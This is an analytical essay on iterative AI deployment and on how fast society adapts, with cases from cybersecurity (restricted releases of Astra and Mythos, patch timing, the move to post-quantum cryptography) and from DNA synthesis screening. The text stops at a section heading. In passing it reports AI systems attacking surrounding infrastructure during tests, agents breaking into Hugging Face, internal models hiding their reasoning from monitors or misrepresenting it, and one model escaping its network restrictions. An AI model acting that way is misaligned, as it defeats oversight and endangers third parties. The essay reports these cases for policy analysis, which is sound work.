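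The repairs were not ready by then. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time to be useful, but the one it published in November caught about 95% of GPT-2's output. If one text in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5% of both human and machine texts, then out of 10,000 texts it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so about 84% of the texts it flags were written by people.

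Withholding GPT-2 also became less effective over time. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still finished the schedule, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. The process produced nine months of useful research, but GPT-2 was too weak to show whether the method prevents serious harm.

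### The strategy and its assumptions

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the practice a general strategy in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is better than a sudden one because it gives people time to work out what they want, and governments time to regulate, while the stakes are still fairly low. He wanted to avoid humanity having "one shot to get it right".

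1. The developer releases a model somewhat more capable than the last, often to a few users first or with some functions switched off.
2. Users discover uses and misuses that the developer's own tests missed.
3. The developer repairs the model and its safeguards.
4. People outside the company adjust. Firms change how they work, and legislators write rules.
5. The developer releases the next model.

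The cycle depends on three assumptions. Failures must be recoverable, since nobody can learn from a mistake that destroys the means of correcting it. The steps must be small enough for lessons about one model to apply to the next. And the interval between releases must be longer than the time people need to adjust. If a new model arrives every T months and adjustment takes A months, people finish adjusting to a model when it is A/T releases old.

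Altman thought that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe and that, even with iterative deployment, developers might need to slow down at critical moments to give society time to adapt. He also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress (s/c in the previous section) to rise. He wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race.

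Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that this moment would ever be recognisable. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* he compared the company to an oil firm that promises to act responsibly once climate change becomes a crisis, but may wait for a final proof that never comes. Altman had given no number or test that would trigger the change.

OpenAI became more confident in the strategy. In a post for the company's tenth anniversary, Altman called iterative deployment one of its best decisions and said it had become the industry standard. OpenAI had also come to see the arrival of AGI as gradual, which changed how it viewed its earlier caution over GPT-2. According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the GPT-2 release was already iterative and that the caution was reasonable given what people knew in 2019.

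### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 OpenAI had a partial answer to Alexander. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules, defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and seven months later it had a model at Critical.

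On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached it. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the advanced hacking functions at first, and wider access for cyber defenders was to follow.

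OpenAI's own figures suggest that the repair step helps somewhat. On a set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. On the test that OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra in none. However, that test covers a kind of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about. At a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, but would then have to get past OpenAI's other filters.

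OpenAI's release stages had become much shorter since GPT-2. OpenAI took nine months to go from releasing the smallest GPT-2 to releasing the largest, while the public had 27 days between the first warning about Astra and the start of its release. Few outsiders could have done much in 27 days beyond reading about it. Outside pressure had slowed one earlier release, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public, as SiliconANGLE reported in *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

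### How fast models arrive and firms adapt

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after the first Astra. With T at two and a half months, a law that takes three years from first alarm to enforcement takes effect more than 14 releases after the alarm. Counting other companies' models shortens the interval further. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released eight models between 9 and 18 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI full time, returned from a holiday that month and reported that OpenAI's release had got lost among everything else and that he had not yet assessed what the new models could do.

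Counting releases exaggerates the problem because many of them change little. When Mowshowitz assessed GPT-6.2 Astra, he found it more intelligent but less useful in several ways, and he kept mostly using an older Anthropic model. How fast people adopt AI at all is a more informative measure.

The best American figures on business use of AI come from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Simon Willison, a software developer, explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses every fortnight in rotation, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. OpenAI replaced its flagship model in less time than that. The share of businesses answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey period that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every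 two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points a month, half of American firms will use AI in about three years, or in a little over two if adoption follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies.

The series is short because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began to ask about "any of its business functions", which covers office tasks such as drafting emails. Comparing answers from before and after the change would show a jump caused by the new wording. The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence".

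Large firms are well ahead of small ones in using AI. Willison's averages up to October are 40.7% for businesses with 250 or more employees and 23.3% for those with one to four. Even among adopters, use is narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a supplement to the same survey, reports that 57% of the firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26 used it in three or fewer business functions.

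Firms seem to know their own plans for AI. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption had matched that. This is the kind of orderly adjustment Altman hoped for, and it supports iterative deployment for these firms, particularly since a firm that has learned to work with one model can often switch to the next easily. Adjusting to misuse is harder, because an attacker may need only one new ability, and even firms that don't use AI have to be ready for it.

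### Does diffusion set the real pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that the speed of new models matters much less than most of this debate supposes. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. AI affects the world through adoption, which is slow because organisations must change their routines, train people and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because the factories had to be reorganised around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a similar course, with supervising AI making up more and more of human work, and they favour making society more resilient over restricting who may build powerful models.

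*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, is consistent with this. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, far more than in the Census figures, probably because the two surveys ask different questions of different firms. But executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. If AI has changed so little in the firms that use it, there is still time to adjust to its economic effects.

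The most important reply is that some dangers can arrive before AI is widely adopted. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, argued that AI companies can automate their own research while the rest of the economy looks normal. Yudkowsky had similarly doubted that world output would give much warning. The paper's other main reply is that people adopt AI faster than their institutions do, because a doctor or a lawyer can start using a chatbot without asking anyone. The first reply has since become stronger. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research, while most American firms still reported no use of AI.

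Slow adoption also slows defence. A hospital that takes five years to change its software will be slow to misuse AI, but equally slow to use it to find the security holes in its own systems, and criminal groups don't face the same procurement delays. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing about jobs and the slow routes through the economy, and least convincing about misuse and loss of control, where a few people or a single company can do the damage. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in use at one company.

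### Adapting to a capability that is already out

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the value of resilience but take the most extreme dangers more seriously. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They trace a danger from the development of a capability to its final effects and look for points where society can intervene. The examples below concern a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid.

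| Stage | Intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Change what developers build | Train the model to resist requests for attacks |
| Diffusion | Control who gets access | Staged release |
| Use | Avoidance: make the harmful act harder or costlier | International agreements to prosecute attackers |
| Initial harm | Defence: make the attempt fail | Use AI to find and patch flaws |
| Impact | Remedy: limit the damage | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid |

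The measures in the first two rows modify or restrict the capability itself, and Bernardi and colleagues expect them to get harder over time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Governments cannot watch every small developer, and anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can often remove its safeguards cheaply. The measures in the last three rows work however many people have the model.

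To adapt, a society has to repeat three steps: identify the risks, choose responses, and put them in place and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it is good at this. They recommend staged release to give people more time for these steps, and they warn that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can deal with them, especially where the damage is permanent. They also note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. They don't estimate how long a round takes for AI, so we can't tell from their paper whether 75 days is enough. It might be for an information campaign, but rebuilding part of a power grid takes years.

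### Competition and habit

Releases may also shorten the intervals that the strategy relies on. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it attracted more public attention than any earlier chatbot, and within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red" and begun building a rival. Three years later, after Google's Gemini 3 did well, Altman declared a code red to improve ChatGPT. The Information reported that he told colleagues OpenAI was about to launch a model that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. A release meant to give society time to adjust can therefore push competitors to release sooner, and Altman had named an unsafe race as a reason to change course.

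Defenders of iterative deployment can argue that the race would have happened anyway. As evidence, they can point to GPT-2, which other groups replicated within months although OpenAI had held back the full version. But those were research groups with modest budgets. ChatGPT showed that there was a large market, which drew in far more money than a research paper would have. Releasing a model quietly to researchers would probably have provoked less of a race, but also taught OpenAI less about misuse. Not releasing models at all risks an overhang, in which capability builds up in private and then reaches the public in one large jump.

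People may also stop worrying after repeated releases, because each one that passes without disaster makes the next look safer. This evidence is weaker than it feels. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, a company's record is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to 14% per release. Even that calculation assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the earlier ones, although it is designed to be more capable.

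In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 because the model could write plausible prose, and in 2026 it released a model that could break into hardened systems. OpenAI may have become more tolerant of danger through habit. It can reply that it learned which fears were exaggerated, now has safeguards it lacked in 2019, and tightened its restrictions as models approached real danger. Its handling of the Hugging Face agents is less reassuring, because staff who received an alert in June let the tests continue.

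### Models that stay inside the company

Iterative deployment assumes that the public gets access to each new level of capability soon after the developer does. In November 2026 this looked doubtful. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some models concealed their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

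Her sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But she could point to public evidence that unreleased models were unusually strong. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. Neither company had formally decided to stop releasing models, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

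Nobody outside the companies knows how long the delay is between internal and public models. In one case it was at least two months. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture about two months earlier and that it was still using only in a limited, monitored way. If time horizons double every four months, a two-month delay means that the public is adapting to models with horizons about 30% shorter than those of the companies' internal models. A six-month delay would make them about 65% shorter.

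OpenAI drew the opposite lesson from the same model. Limited internal use had exposed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI took this as confirmation that iterative deployment works. That is fair for the developer's own learning, because staff can act as the first users and the company can pause the model. But only the first three steps of the cycle happen inside the company, and teachers, hospitals and legislators learn nothing from a model they do not know about.

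Harm can also come before any release. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack had never been public. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI has accepted this in practice. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model got past its network restrictions. According to unwire.hk, OpenAI now requires training environments for frontier models to be cut off from the internet.

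Holding a dangerous model back still protects the public from people who would misuse it. But it also makes the eventual release a larger step, and leaves a few companies with abilities that nobody else can examine. Publishing what a model can do before anyone outside can use it would reduce both problems. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers report their development plans and the risks of deployment, so that governments and others can begin to adapt early. OpenAI's notice about Astra on 7 August was a step in that direction, but it covered only one ability, and OpenAI chose when to publish it.

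## Cybersecurity: Claude Mythos and the time defenders had

OpenAI's restricted release of Astra followed an example Anthropic had set five months earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human specialists, and gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence. Hacking is a good test of the argument about response time because the response has concrete steps, and researchers have at least rough measurements of how long they take. Somebody finds a flaw, somebody writes a patch (a correction to the program), and everyone who runs the program installs it.

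### Who had Mythos, and when

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in free usage (Quartz, 2026). It listed eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, it added about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). These included power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

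Anthropic had the model well before April. The newsletter Tech Trenches, which is hostile to the company, cites an October post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In June Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, for general use. It has limited the Mythos line itself to vetted organisations through versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to the announcements collected on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. US export controls once cut off even those users, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations after the government approved it.

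According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it. Nobody has shown that the group did any damage, but a developer that plans on months of exclusive access should expect some people to get in early.

By 2 June, according to Anthropic, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or about 25 per partner per week. Mythos had made flaws easier to find, but repairs went much more slowly, so a backlog built up. In April Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, which is why it withheld the details. In May it said it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them (14%). Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked it to send reports more slowly.

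### How strong Mythos was, and how soon others caught up

The best outside evidence on Mythos comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In April it ran Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated company network, in a 32-step exercise that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the exercise in three of the ten runs, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps per run. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows what the model could do against a weakly protected target. Real companies are better protected, though how much better varies widely.

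At the end of April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same exercise in two runs out of ten, compared with three out of ten for Mythos. Ten runs each are too few to tell the models apart, since Mythos's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and GPT-5.5's with a rate from 3% to 56%. So GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos about three weeks after Mythos was announced, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public, with filters meant to refuse hacking requests.

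AISI also tracks an 80% time horizon for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. These results may reflect a one-off jump, as Toby Ord argued about Anthropic's general progress.

Some of this capability was publicly available even before April. AISLE, a security company, reported that small open-weight models, which anyone can download, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE had shown the models the relevant code, and finding that code is a large part of the work. The result suggests that Anthropic's publicity overstated how new the ability was, though it doesn't show that anyone with a small model could have searched a whole operating system.

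Open-weight models matter most for misuse because no company can filter requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer. AISI estimates that they trail the frontier by four to seven months. Counted from 7 April, that gap means open-weight models would reach Mythos's ability between early August and early November 2026. Counted from February, when Anthropic already had the model, the range starts in June. These dates are projected from an average gap, and the gap for a particular skill can be longer.

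### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, named this interval the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It is the time between the first frontier model with a capability and the point when that capability becomes widely available. Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner expects falling costs to defeat attempts to keep a capability in few hands. She would rather use the limited time to make society harder to hurt.

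For a software flaw, what is left of the buffer is

margin = B − (F + W + I)

where B is the buffer, F the time to find the flaw, W the time to write a patch and I the time to install it. AISI's estimate gives a B of four to seven months. The Glasswing partners took eight weeks to find their first 10,000 serious flaws, so F is about 1.8 months for a flaw found late in that search. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at about two weeks, or 0.5 months, though that average leaves out the many flaws that nobody had patched yet. For installation, Verizon's annual report on data breaches for 2026 gives a median of 43 days, or 1.4 months, to fully fix flaws that attackers are known to be using.

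| Case | Wait for access | Find | Write | Install | Total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm, current software | 0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 months | 0.3 to 3.3 months |
| Same firm, buffer counted from the end of February | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 months | −1.0 to 2.0 months |
| Machine that its owner can update once a year | 0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | up to 12 | up to 14.3 months | as low as −10.3 to −7.3 months |
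| Device whose maker has stopped writing patches | 0 | 1.8 | never | – | – | none, however long the buffer |

The median firm just about makes it, but half of firms are slower, and Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of those known dangerous flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The wait in the second row is the time between February and the start of Project Glasswing. If Anthropic had brought in its partners in February, they would have gained at least five weeks without making the public less safe, provided they could keep the model secure.

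Withholding Mythos from the public did not lengthen B while other developers kept working. A slowdown by the leader alone can even shorten the next buffer, because followers close the gap while the leader waits. If all developers slowed to half speed, followers would need about twice as long to cover the same distance, and a buffer of four to seven months would become one of eight to fourteen. The first two rows of the table would then be comfortably positive. The machine with an annual update would still be exposed in the worst case, though only just if the buffer were fourteen months. The doubling assumes that followers trail because they do the same research later. If they catch up by copying the leader's outputs, slower progress would lengthen the buffer by less.

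### Exploit times and patch times

The buffer applies to flaws that defenders find first. Attackers also find flaws, and they now exploit them sooner. Mandiant, Google's security company, measures time to exploit as the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and five days in 2023. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

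A firm that takes 43 days to install patches would have finished 20 days before the average attack in 2018 and 2019, but 50 days after it in 2025. The comparison is rough because it sets Mandiant's mean against Verizon's median, and the two firms study different incidents. Mandiant also counts only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all flaws. Still, a change of 70 days is too large for these differences to explain, and most of it came before models could find serious flaws on their own.

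Installing patches faster is only part of the remedy, because it doesn't stop attacks that start before a patch exists. Early access to a model like Mythos helps against those attacks, because vendors can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

Many systems can't take patches quickly or at all. A hospital scanner may need fresh safety checks after any software change, and a power station's control system may run for years between planned stoppages. Owners of such equipment can isolate it from other networks, watch it closely or replace it. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, told government system operators to isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing*. Isolation protects old machines against most remote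 attackers, but owners lose whatever the network connection was for.

### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

Earlier writers on the balance between attack and defence had mostly asked which side a given technology favours. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the answer can change as both sides invest more, and that in several cases growth in investment favours attack at first and defence later. In a ground war, for instance, small armies on a long front leave gaps that an invader can pass through. Once both armies are large enough for the defender to fill the front, adding troops to both sides helps the defender.

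Software flaws follow the same logic. Suppose that a program has n flaws, and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

n × p × (1 − p)

Suppose an attacker and a defender each have a probability p of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is small when p is near zero, because the attacker finds little. It is largest when p is 50% and shrinks again as p approaches 100%, because the defender finds nearly everything. With 20 flaws, the expected number is 1.8 when p is 10%, 5 when p is 50%, and 0.2 when p is 99%. But an attacker needs only one flaw, so the defender is not much safer until p is very high. The chance that the attacker has at least one is still 85% when p is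 90%, and falls to 18% only when p reaches 99%.

The argument assumes that both sides invest equally, that the number of flaws is limited, and that defenders repair what they find. Software companies now write a lot of code with AI, which adds flaws, and if they add flaws faster than they find them, the late phase never comes. Anthropic said in April that it also expected defenders to gain more in the end, after a dangerous transition. The 10,000 flaws its partners have found are consistent with this expectation, but they don't show how many remain.

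What speed does to the dangerous phase depends on how long repairs take. Suppose that both sides have the same tools, that the odds of finding any given flaw double every d months, and that the defender's repair takes effect L months after discovery. Write k for 2^(L/d). The share of flaws that attackers can use then peaks at

k / (1 + √k)²

and the average flaw stays usable for

L / (1 − 2^(−L/d))

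months in all. The table compares a system that its owner repairs within a month with one that takes two years, each at two rates of progress.

| Repair time | Odds double every | Peak share of flaws open to attackers | Average time a flaw is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 27% | 6 months |
| 1 month | 8 months | 26% | 12 months |
| 24 months | 4 months | 79% | 24 months |
| 24 months | 8 months | 55% | 27 months |

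For the quickly repaired system, halving the rate of progress barely lowers the peak and nearly doubles the time that flaws stay open, so its owner would be better off getting through the dangerous phase quickly. For the slowly repaired system, halving the rate lowers the peak from 79% to 55% and adds only about three months of exposure. High peaks are worse than the averages suggest, because an attacker who can strike many old systems at once can exhaust the people who repair them.

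Faster AI therefore affects a browser that updates itself overnight differently from a water company's pumps, and people who disagree about whether it is good for cybersecurity may have different systems in mind. Systems that are slow to repair matter more on the route from cyber misuse to catastrophe, because they include power, water and hospitals, which a society can least do without. In the model, attackers and defenders get the same tools at the same time. Giving defenders the tools a month earlier would have the same effect as cutting a month from the repair time.

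### Replacing cryptography

Sometimes the flaw is in mathematics that many programs share, and fixing it means replacing that mathematics everywhere. Computers use cryptography online mainly for key establishment, which lets two machines agree on a secret key that hides their messages from eavesdroppers, and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. The older methods for both, such as RSA, rely on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but that a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems that should be too hard for both kinds of computer.

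Work on the replacement began long before AI was a concern. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked researchers for candidate algorithms in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. In June 2026 President Trump set deadlines in an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). Federal agencies must move their most important systems to the new methods for key establishment by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. The order leaves national security systems to separate rules. If agencies meet those dates, the response will have taken about 15 years from NIST's first request.

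The alarm grew in the last days of November, when Anthropic published mathematical results, obtained with a powerful model, on the lattice problems that underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new NIST standards meant to replace RSA. The results did not affect RSA itself. Anthropic described no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run", as quoted by Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The internet company Cloudflare was calmer. Its *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) points out that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy.

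On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's announcement, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". They judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but urged industry and government to upgrade quickly. They did not name the companies, the algorithms or the discoveries.

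The statement establishes less than some readers thought. After a rumour spread that AI had cracked RSA, experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not determine whether the agencies meant Anthropic's work. They noted that the NSA's separate guidance for military and classified networks left the lattice standards in place and included no claim that anyone had broken the older algorithms operators had to remove. That guidance even allows larger RSA keys as a stopgap.

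On the same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, declared their strong support for a faster transition (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Their statement shows that they agree on the direction, but it is not independent evidence of a new danger, since Anthropic was one of the signatories and several of the others sell the upgraded services.

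| Who | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must resist quantum attack | From 1 January 2027 |
| Cloudflare | Complete transition | 2027 (previously 2029) |
| Google | Its own transition | 2029 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Key establishment | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Signatures | End of 2031 |
| Large UK organisations | Complete transition | 2035 |

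On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) brought forward its date for fully adopting post-quantum encryption by two years and gave AI-accelerated research as a reason. So alarm can shorten a response lag, at least for a company that had spent almost a decade preparing. Other organisations are less prepared. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that 73% of the browser connections people make through Cloudflare already use post-quantum encryption, but only 18% of origin servers, the machines that hold the websites' content, support it. Servers lag because somebody has to upgrade each one, while browsers update automatically. Aviation, healthcare and industrial control are among the slowest to change.

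Hardware takes even longer to change. Many devices check the signature on their start-up software with a key or method built into a chip. The NSA warned that these are especially hard to update, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Anyone who buys the wrong device now may therefore have to replace it later. Adding engineers does little to speed up the life cycle of a satellite or a water pump. This is why the NSA wants the rule for new purchases to apply years before most old equipment is retired.

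Replacing encryption late also does harm that patching late does not, because new encryption cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can. Suppose a medical record must stay private for ten years. If a hospital sends it under the old encryption at the end of 2030, the record is safe only if nobody can break that encryption before the end of 2040. If the hospital had finished its transition at the end of 2027, the old encryption would need to hold only until the end of 2037.

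Slower AI progress would give organisations more time for this transition, because most of the delay comes from equipment and procurement, which AI does little to speed up. They would still need to make the transition, since engineers are also building quantum computers. Anthropic's result also raises the possibility that AI will find weaknesses in the new algorithms while organisations are still installing them. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor therefore told Otto that the priority was "crypto-agility", meaning that an organisation knows where it uses cryptography and can replace it without disrupting its business. Agility costs more at the start but makes the next replacement faster, whichever algorithm turns out to be weak.

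## Biosecurity: DNA screening, vaccines and AI-assisted biology

Defences against a new pathogen take longer to deploy than a software patch, which a company can copy to a billion machines at almost no cost. Someone has to design a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture every dose and vaccinate people, and then the immune system needs a couple of weeks to respond. Stockpiled drugs and vaccines help only against threats that somebody foresaw, and new factories take years to build.

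That makes it worth stopping an attacker before there is anything to release. A model can give advice, but it cannot supply biological material. Laboratories buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order from a sequence the customer sends as text. Many of these companies screen their orders by comparing each sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens and checking who the customer is. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, treats synthetic DNA as the most promising place to intervene, because an order shows both what somebody wants and who wants it.

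### Ten months to repair the screening

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked whether AI could defeat DNA screening. Protein-design tools can rewrite a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its structure, and perhaps its effect, stays the same. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated such variants on a computer and tested them against the screening that two large DNA companies used. For one toxin, up to 100% of the variants got through, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* (Ticong, 2025). Jake Beal, whose team makes one of the screening programs, ran 10,000 altered versions of a toxin through the software, which caught almost none.

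| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2023 | Wittmann and Horvitz complete an internal report on the weakness |
| Same month | At a workshop, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advises them not to distribute it |
| Ten months of work | Microsoft, DNA companies and makers of screening software write a repair and distribute it worldwide |
| After the repair | The team spends weeks discussing with government agencies what it can safely publish, and the journal *Science* rejects a first version as too vague to reproduce |
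| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study, and a nonprofit decides who may see the restricted details |

*Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, describes the workshop and the rejection. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* is the source for the ten months. The published study is Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, in Science News, reports that the study covers about 76,000 designs for 72 harmful proteins. After the repair, the screening tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer models rated more likely to work, according to an earlier version of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

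Nobody made any of these proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. The 97% is an average across the tools in the study, and it applies only to companies that use the repaired software. Still, a flagged order includes a customer's name and delivery address, so a failed attempt is riskier for an attacker than a request that a chatbot refuses.

The adaptation buffer was zero in this case, because many of the design tools were open source before anyone looked for the problem. Defenders spent ten months working on a weakness that anybody with the same idea could have found. In software, attackers would probably have used it. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, told reporters that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people trying to cause harm "may be very close to zero" (Michigan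 Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025)). So defenders had time because there were hardly any attackers, and that protection could disappear quickly if AI made an attack look feasible to more people.

According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz suggested updating screening tools constantly, like an operating system. This part of biological defence can be made faster because it is mostly code and coordination, but it is badly short of people. IFP counts fewer than 50 worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

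### Four years to make screening compulsory

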